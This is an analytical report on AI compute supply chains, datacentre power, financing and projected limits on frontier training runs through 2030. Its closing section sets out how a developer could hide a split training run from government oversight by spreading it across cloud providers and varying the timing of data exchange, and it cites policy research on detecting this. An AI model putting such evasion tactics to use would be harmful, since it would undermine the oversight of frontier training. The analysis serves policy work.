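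A lack of money isn't limiting SK hynix's chip supply. S&P Global (2026) reports that the company raised its 2026 investment budget to the high 40 trillions of won, while analysts expected revenue of about 103 trillion won in the third quarter alone.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, with a family of methods called CoWoS. These mount the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose fine wiring carries data between them at high speed. TrendForce expects one version, CoWoS-L, to remain the main method for AI chips through 2028, according to I-Connect007.

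Larger packages strain capacity further because fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC's largest package in volume production covers about 4,300 mm², or five times the maximum area of a single exposure. By area alone, at most 16 fit on a 300 mm wafer. The company is developing packages of nine and 14 times the maximum exposure area, and at most five of the largest would fit. It is also working on CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels and wastes less space at the edges.

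Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers that hold accelerators, and some large cloud companies build their own. More firms can do this work than can make leading-edge chips. By October 2025, NVIDIA's 3 million Blackwell chips would have filled about 42,000 racks of 72 chips each. If the industry supplied 2 million chips a quarter, it would have to build about 28,000 such racks in that time.

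### Which stage is the tightest?

In 2023, the main bottleneck was packaging. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI chips on a lack of capacity for CoWoS, the company's advanced packaging technology. By October 2025, TSMC described both wafer production and packaging as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's investor call.

By late 2026, the strongest evidence pointed to 3 nm wafers as the constraint on supply. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its planned output, but it is now building more 3 nm fabs because demand is so high. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't say whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Wccftech's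 *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that Wei expects shortages to last into 2027 and beyond.

HBM is the second-tightest constraint and may be just as tight as the first. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it expected supply to stay short of demand even in 2027. Packaging capacity hasn't become easy to get either. Wallstreetcn, the site that published 张's article, reported in October 2026 that TSMC had ordered $2 billion of silicon interposers from the US manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

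This ranking is uncertain because most of the evidence comes from suppliers, who benefit when customers expect a shortage and order early. Sales of a sold-out product also don't measure how much more customers would have bought.

NVIDIA's costs provide some independent evidence of supply pressure, though they don't show which stage of the supply chain is responsible. The company expects its revenue to rise 12% next quarter and its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72%. This implies that its cost of goods sold will rise 25–29%. More expensive parts would explain the increase, but so would the early costs of producing Vera Rubin.

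### From revenue to gigawatts

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Datacentre products brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. A rough conversion to power is

**facility power = datacentre revenue ÷ price per rack × power per rack**

Epoch AI cites an estimate of $3 million for a GB300 rack from the bank HSBC and reports that Apple paid $3.7–4 million. At $3.5 million per rack, NVIDIA's revenue for one quarter would equal the price of about 30,700 racks, which contain 2.2 million chips. If each rack needs 196 kW, the figure calculated earlier for the GB200, they would need 6.0 GW of facility power, as much as five or six campuses the size of Abilene.

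| Change to the calculation | Facility power |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 GW |
| $3 million per rack | 7.0 GW |
| $4 million per rack | 5.3 GW |
| Exclude 18% of revenue as networking equipment | 4.9 GW |
| 252 kW per rack | 7.7 GW |
| All the changes that lower the result | 4.3 GW |
| All the changes that raise it | 9.0 GW |

Networking was 18% of NVIDIA's datacentre revenue in late 2025. Excluding all of it would remove too much, because the price of a rack includes the links inside it. The 252 kW figure assumes that GB300 chips run at their 1,400 W limit and that the whole datacentre draws 2.5 times the chips' own power, the multiplier Epoch AI uses.

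The estimate could be too low because other companies assemble many racks and keep part of the price, so NVIDIA earns less than $3.5 million per rack. Epoch AI's method avoids this problem by dividing NVIDIA's revenue from computing products by what NVIDIA earns per chip. With Epoch AI's range of $38,000–49,000 per GB300, and the same 18% removed for networking, NVIDIA would have sold 1.8 to 2.3 million chips. This agrees well with the rack calculation, although both methods rely on 2025 prices.

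Vera Rubin is the main reason those prices may be out of date. It brought in $20 billion of the quarter's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). A Vera Rubin rack draws 36–67% more power than a GB200 rack, but if it costs more than about $5–6 million, the $20 billion represents less power than the calculation assumes.

### Google's and Amazon's chips

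Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so the same revenue can't be used to estimate their supply. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 through its design partner, Broadcom. A TPU v7 costs Google about $12,000 and has 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. A GB300 is slightly faster but costs three to four times as much, so a dollar spent on TPUs adds much more demand for electricity than a dollar spent on GB300s.

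If Google had put all its 2025 spending into v7 chips, it would have bought about a million, or 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If v7 chips need as much power per unit of computing as GB200s, that is about 2.6 GW of chips a year, or 0.65 GW per quarter. Google bought mostly older models in 2025, so this is only a guide to the scale. If its spending grew by 70% in 2026, about the recent growth rate of the largest cloud companies' investment, the total would be 1.1 GW per quarter.

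Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. At New Carlisle, each chip needs roughly 0.85 kW of IT power, which implies 1.0–1.2 kW of facility power. At that delivery rate, Amazon's chips would add 0.3–0.4 GW of facility power demand per quarter, and probably more now that Trainium3 is available.

Together, the three companies' chips needed about 7 GW of new facility power per quarter in late 2026, or nearly 30 GW a year. NVIDIA's share is by far the largest source of uncertainty.

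### Are chips waiting for electricity?

If chips arrived faster than power, they would sit in warehouses or unpowered buildings. Epoch AI's estimate of about 30 GW for AI datacentres at the end of 2025 can't show whether this happened, because it is the power that all the chips sold would need if they were running.

No public source counts all the datacentre power coming online. Between spring and November 2026, Colossus 2, Abilene and New Carlisle together added roughly 1.5 GW of IT power, or up to about 2 GW of facility power. NVIDIA's revenue over the six months to October implies that it sold chips needing about 11 GW. These three campuses, among the world's largest, therefore took only a small part of the supply, and most of the rest must have gone to sites that attract much less attention.

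Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many chips have been sold but aren't yet running. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of these, 16 million were running if each chip starts work one quarter after its sale, or 12 million if the delay is two quarters. At about 1.5 kW each, the remaining 4 to 8 million would have needed 6–12 GW.

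Shipping and installation always take time, so a gap between chips sold and chips installed doesn't prove that power is short. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install equipment, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. NVIDIA may also record a sale when a server maker buys the chips, before they reach a datacentre. When sales are growing quickly, even a constant delay leaves more chips waiting each quarter.

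The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Working chips were therefore scarce, either because too few existed or because too few had power. TSMC has more direct evidence about power, because it sent its own teams to check construction and electricity at US datacentres. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that their reports were good and that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, since its fabs could end up idle if customers couldn't use their chips. But it also benefits when investors are confident, and Wei gave no figures.

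There is no clear evidence of a large and growing stock of idle chips. Power still limits some developers and locations, as the demand for generators and small sites shows. The best test would be for cloud companies to report how many accelerators they own but haven't yet switched on.

### How buyers get their share

The largest buyers reserve supply years ahead. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Judging by its gross margin, the products it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of purchases, or a shorter period if NVIDIA keeps growing. They also leave less wafer, memory and packaging capacity for competing chip designers.

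Wei says that TSMC doesn't favour some customers over others. But TSMC plans new capacity with its customers and their customers, so companies that can commit early have more influence over what it builds. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has become more open about its bargaining power.

NVIDIA's sales are spreading beyond the largest cloud companies. Those companies spent $60.1 billion on its datacentre products in the quarter, about 70% more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

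Most frontier developers don't buy many chips themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the chips each developer was using at the end of 2025. The two right-hand columns show each developer's share of the world's working chips, assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use.

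| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share with a one-quarter delay | Share with a two-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% | 5% |
| **All five** | **6.13 million** | **38%** | **51%** |

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, scientific software and many other services run on the chips that these five developers don't use.

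Developers can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Some analysts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 GW and an estimated 1.4 GW a year earlier. Together they would need to add 7–9 GW, about as much as chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon add in one quarter.

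Developers can also rent from one another. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI covers all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying much more than the usual price.

Training also competes with serving users for chips. At OpenAI, the share of chips used for research and training fell to about half in 2025. That estimate probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them could raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, with about 60% of that larger total serving users. Growing demand from users can therefore slow the growth of training even when chip production keeps rising.

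### China

US export controls keep China's AI companies from buying NVIDIA's best chips. NVIDIA responded to the first rules with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, which the US government banned in October 2023. It then sold an even weaker chip, the H20, until the government blocked it in April 2025. Epoch AI expected NVIDIA to sell the older H200 in China in 2026, but NVIDIA's November forecast includes no sales of datacentre computing products there. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) lists new US export rules among the uncertainties NVIDIA faces.

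Chinese companies make their own accelerators, but in much smaller quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest producer, made chips equivalent to 180,000 H100s in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller competitor, sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Each has about a quarter of an H100's peak speed, so together they were equivalent to about 29,000 H100s.

The two companies together produced about 560,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, around 5% of what the main chip designers sold worldwide. At a single site, all of those chips would have provided less computing power than the Abilene campus does now. NVIDIA's sales in the quarter to October 2026 were roughly ten times the two companies' 2025 output.

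The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI put it at 800,000. Epoch AI suspects that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely in China. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported HBM. Growth in its output therefore depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace both.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026, and that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators. If both succeeded, they would together produce 0.6 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, depending on which estimate of Huawei's 2025 production is correct. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of what NVIDIA sold in one quarter.

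Electricity is a much smaller obstacle for China at this scale. At the worldwide average of about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, its 2025 chips would need 0.8 GW. Even if they used three times as much electricity for the same arithmetic, they would need 2.5 GW, far less than the largest high-voltage direct-current lines can carry. China can therefore make up for less efficient chips by using more electricity, but only if it can make enough chips.

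## How fast can frontier training compute keep growing?

Power, chips, money, the supply of training data and the minimum time each training step takes all limit how large a training run can be. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a run these limits would allow in 2030, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check many of its assumptions.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Training compute was growing about fourfold per year when Epoch AI published its study. Six more years at that rate would take the largest run from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated separately how much training compute each limit would allow by 2030.

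| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time per step | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that developers would be limited first by power and then by chips. It did not predict whether anyone would pay for such a run.

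The range for data is so wide because the compute that a dataset can support grows with the square of its size. The study assumes that developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found efficient. The number of parameters is then the number of tokens divided by 20, and the formula given earlier becomes

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × tokens² ÷ 20**

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same data several times, but they discard much of the available data as low quality.

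Synthetic data could remove this limit, but Epoch AI estimated that generating a full training set of good synthetic data would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total compute needed. Recent models may need more data than the study assumed, because developers train mixture-of-experts models on more tokens per active parameter. The 10 GW design described earlier uses 2,000 trillion tokens, four times the text on the indexed web.

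The minimum time per step comes from work that chips can't do in parallel. Each layer needs the previous layer's results, so adding chips doesn't shorten the sequence. The study counts eight matrix multiplications per layer in each step, four forward and four backward. Each takes at least 13.7 microseconds, with 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for sharing the result among eight chips. The total is about 110 microseconds per layer, or up to 400 when the chips are in different servers.

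A model with 200 layers would therefore need at least 22 to 80 milliseconds per step. The 10 GW design takes 1.8 million steps, so the unavoidable delays would total 11 to 40 hours of a 100-day run. With the study's assumed batch size of 60 million tokens, the same run would take 33 million steps, and the delays would total at least 8 to 31 days. This limit is still distant, provided developers can use very large batches.

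### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is very close to the study's trend. Growth of 4 times per year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 gives 9.0 × 10²⁶ in September 2026. But the record grew unevenly, rising tenfold in the eleven months before Grok 4's release and less than doubling in the next fourteen.

The assumptions behind the forecast have done less well.

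| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One site could have 1–5 GW by 2030 | Colossus 2 already has 1.5–1.7 GW |
| US AI datacentres will have about 30 GW in 2030 | All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW |
| Links between sites will carry 4–20 Pbps by 2030 | Meta describes links of 16–48 Pbps |
| Chip output will grow 30–100% per year | Output has grown about 75% per year |
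| Packaging and memory limit chip output, but wafers don't | TSMC's 3 nm wafers are probably the tightest stage |
| One run could use 26% of US AI power | OpenAI had 11–15% of the world's working chips and used about half of them for research and training |
| Runs will become three times as long | GPT-6 Astra's run probably took less than three months |
| Moving to 8-bit numbers will double efficiency | NVIDIA measured a 22% gain in useful speed |

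The figure for chip output comes from Epoch AI's finding that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. The study expected each chip to become 44% faster per year, and dividing 2.5 by 1.44 gives growth of about 75% per year in the number of chips.

The study generally underestimated how quickly companies could build computing capacity and overestimated how much of it one training run could use. These errors partly cancel out. Its estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 6 GW in 2030 is based on the 27 MW used to train Llama 3, multiplied by 5,000 for the larger run and divided by 24 for better chips, 8-bit numbers and longer training.

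With newer inputs, the divisor in this calculation falls from 24 to about 13. These inputs assume that hardware efficiency improves by 40% per year for six years, 8-bit numbers add a further 22%, and the run takes 100 days instead of Llama's 72. The run then needs between 10 and 11 GW, still within EPRI's range of 4–16 GW for 2030. Training for seven months would reduce the requirement to 5 GW.

### Which limit comes first?

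Power, chips and money each limit the size of a training run, and the tightest limit determines the largest run possible. The calculation here compares the limits year by year, assuming that every run lasts 100 days at 30% utilisation. A gigawatt then delivers 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, and this rises by 40% per year as hardware improves. Each limit below is the power available for one run at the end of the year.

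The site power calculation starts with Colossus 2, at about 1.6 GW of facility power. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 2.0 GW of total facility power. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should have about 2.9 GW in 2028. The calculation uses 5 GW for 2030, the top of the range in the 2024 study, and a value between the 2028 and 2030 figures for 2029.

**Linked power.** Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for itself in 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. The calculation then applies the 47% annual growth in AI power that the 2024 study expected, which gives about 18 GW in 2028.

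Other forecasts imply a similar figure. In July 2025, Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. If the largest company had a third of that, as the 2024 study assumed, it would have about 17 GW. EPRI forecast slower growth, with US AI capacity passing 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems.

A developer can't use all of its capacity for one training run, because it also has to serve users. The calculation assumes that the run uses half, which is the share OpenAI used for research and training in 2025. This is generous, since it leaves nothing for experiments during the run.

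The chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. The calculation adds 25 GW in 2026 and 39 GW in 2027, after which annual additions grow by 30% a year, the bottom of the study's range. One developer gets at most 20% of the chips, as in the study, and uses half of them for one run.

The starting rate may be a little low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If those TPUs were as energy-efficient as the GB200, they would need about 2.1 GW, roughly twice the quarterly estimate for Google given earlier.

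Companies were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI datacentres and chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.1 GW New Carlisle datacentre costs $35 billion, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, The Information reports. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 25 GW. This assumes that spending stays at this level through 2030, and that one developer and one training run get the same shares of this capacity as they do of chips.

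| End of year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site power (GW) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Linked power (GW) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Chips (GW) | 5.5 | 9.4 | 14.5 | 21.1 | 29.6 |
| Money (GW) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| FLOP per GW in 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 7.0 × 10²⁷ | 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| **Largest run at one site** | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 2.8 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 × 10²⁸ | 9.6 × 10²⁸ |
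| Tightest limit | Site power | Site power | Site power | Site power | Site power |
| **Largest run across linked sites** | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 8.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 3.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Tightest limit | Linked power | Linked power | Linked power | Power and money | Money |
| Known record if it grows 4× per year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 8.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.4 × 10²⁹ |

If a developer doesn't link sites, power at the largest site is the tightest limit on training compute every year. The known compute record could then keep growing fourfold per year only until about spring 2029. Linking sites would extend that growth by about a year and a half, to late 2030.

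In both cases, the largest possible run only about doubles each year. Known runs have grown faster because they started far below that limit. Once they reach it, their growth has to slow to the same rate.

### How much the assumptions matter

If utilisation were lower, at the 21% that NVIDIA's tests imply for 8-bit training, known runs would reach either limit five or six months earlier. Longer runs would delay both limits. Training for 8.6 months, the longest that makes sense by the earlier calculation, would let a single site keep up with the trend until the summer of 2030.

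The date also depends on where the trend starts, since a developer may have completed a larger run without publishing its size. Epoch AI's higher trend for the largest run, described earlier, reaches about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027, which is nearly the table's limit for a single site.

The ranking of power, chips and money as limits is less certain than the gap between one site and several. OpenAI had about 9% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If one developer could get 10% instead of 20%, the figures in the rows for chips and money would halve, and money would be the tightest limit on linked runs from 2027. If spending kept growing by 70% per year, as it has at the largest cloud companies, money wouldn't be the tightest limit in any year.

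Serving users could also leave less than half of a developer's capacity for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. If a developer could spare only a quarter of its chips for training, its largest linked run in 2030 would be 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 1.5 times what one 5 GW site could do. In 2026, linking sites wouldn't help, because a quarter of 5.5 GW is less than Colossus 2 has alone.

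### The dispute over a slowdown

In 2024, Epoch AI ranked power first among the limits on growth in training compute, but in a December 2025 newsletter it argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

The 2024 study already included part of this argument. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they need. Developers can therefore pay far more than the normal price for electricity without greatly raising the cost of training. According to the study, the power supply would also be easier to expand than chip production because the energy industry is less concentrated. US companies added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010.

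Other forecasters argued in autumn 2025 that growth would slow after 2026. They pointed out that developers had announced many campuses but no single training system of 5 GW, which the trend would require by 2028. They expected the largest systems of 2027 and 2028 to be about 2 GW, and thought much of the announced capacity was for serving users and running smaller experiments.

So far, the evidence on individual sites favours the sceptics. The record for power at a single site has grown by a factor of about 2.3 per year since mid-2024, but the plans Epoch AI tracks imply a factor of only about 1.5 per year from late 2026 to mid-2028. The plans also include several sites of similar size rather than one much larger site.

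| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 44% of the world's AI computing, and a developer can build a gigawatt site in under two years, so the largest site of late 2028 may not be in the database yet. Growth in power understates growth in computing capacity, because chips keep getting more efficient.

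The evidence on total computing favours the optimists. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter still grows about 2.5-fold per year, well below the sixfold growth of 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrived. The estimate uses NVIDIA's results up to July 2026, before the company reported any Rubin sales.

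The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. A company can keep adding capacity at many sites while its largest site grows slowly. How fast its largest training run grows then depends on whether the company links those sites.

Some of Epoch AI's own staff also expect a slowdown, for reasons other than a shortage of power. One is the time it takes to build a cluster, as Second and Ho (2025) argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If training compute grows fourfold each year and a cluster takes two years to plan and build, the developer has to commit to a cluster that can handle a training run with 16 times the compute of its latest one. If the work takes three years, the factor is 64. A developer may hesitate to spend that much before it knows how well the intermediate models will perform.

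In May 2026, Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's, which can't continue indefinitely. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and their share grows by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

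For training compute to keep growing fourfold each year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, even though each dollar buys more computing every year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Spending in 2026 is already close to 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

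### Can developers pay for it?

AI developers don't earn enough to pay outright for the computing they want. Anthropic, for example, announced a $50 billion plan for US datacentres in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed almost $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money in stages, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders, who can claim the chips if Anthropic stops paying.

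Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the loans, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of these protected loans pay 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Their willingness to lend without a guarantee is the best evidence that investors trust Anthropic's own prospects.

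Separate loans of $15.2 billion will pay for five datacentres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Splitting the work among several developers lets them build in parallel at sites that already have access to power.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Lenders arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone say the chip deal is the first in a programme meant to support more than 20 GW for several AI developers through 2028.

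Repeating the deal for 20 GW of chips would be much harder, because at the same price they would cost about $690 billion. If Broadcom covered the same share as before, it would have to guarantee about $600 billion of loans, although its exposure would fall as developers made their payments. The guarantees also link the risks, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, its suppliers and the resale value of the chips at once.

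Others think money is already the main constraint. The Information described capital as the primary bottleneck in 2026, citing a McKinsey forecast that datacentre demand could reach 156 GW by 2030 and require nearly $7 trillion of investment. The article accompanied a panel of executives from cloud companies that need to raise such sums.

The largest cloud companies are also nearing the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow to spend more, but growth then depends more on how much lenders expect AI to earn.

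The leading developers showed no sign of a funding shortage in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The evidence suggests that a lack of money won't stop the next generation of clusters but could well limit those planned for the end of the decade.

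### What slower growth would mean for AI capabilities

A slowdown in training compute wouldn't stop models from improving, because developers also find better algorithms. EPRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, which has the same effect as tripling compute annually. If actual compute grows 4 times per year, *effective* compute grows 12 times per year.

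| Growth in actual compute | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× per year | 3× per year | 12× per year | 11 months |
| 2× per year | 3× per year | 6× per year | 15 months |
| 2× per year | 2× per year | 4× per year | 20 months |
| None | 3× per year | 3× per year | 25 months |

Halving the growth factor of actual compute would therefore delay each tenfold gain by about four months. The third row covers the case where algorithms also improve more slowly. Researchers test new ideas by training models, so with less additional compute they may find fewer improvements or fail to identify which ones work at large scale. Nobody has reliably measured the size of this effect. AI systems could counteract it by doing more of the research.

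A slowdown in datacentre construction would take time to affect released models. Today's largest sites could provide several times more compute than any known training run has used, so developers could keep increasing the size of their runs for a while even if construction slowed immediately. They also need months to train, test and release a model after a new site opens.

A slowdown would affect serving users less than training. A model of a given quality becomes cheaper to run as algorithms and chips improve, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold per year. Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and faster links as well as faster arithmetic. People could therefore use AI much more even if the largest training runs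 stopped growing.

A slowdown around 2029 would end the exponential growth in compute that has driven much of AI's progress, but Epoch AI stresses that it wouldn't be a "wall". Even if spending on computing stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers and governments might also limit training before developers run out of power or money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the US government block risky training and making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each stronger model used ten times as much compute, and the wait delayed the next run by its full length, growth would fall from 4 times per year to between 3.3 and 3.5 times. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed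 a potentially stricter system in which developers would agree on a series of capability limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Growth could stop until those safeguards were in place. Altman and Brockman suggested pretraining loss as the measure, but, as noted earlier, limiting it wouldn't limit reinforcement learning. Both plans were still proposals in early December 2026.

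### Whether governments could see a split run

Splitting a frontier run across large sites would do little to hide it. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing for such a run, even counting all their sites, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer for *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and so would the construction of the fibre between them. Low-communication training needs far less fibre, so there would be less construction to notice. It would also be easier to divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report it, a tactic that Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call compute structuring in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Providers could look for regular exchanges of data between customers' clusters, but one early internet run exchanged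 updates only every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern. Detection would probably require providers to share information. Reinforcement learning makes detection harder, since rollouts need neither large sites nor fast links. But none of these methods reduces the number of chips a run needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls and other policies based on chip supply to remain useful.
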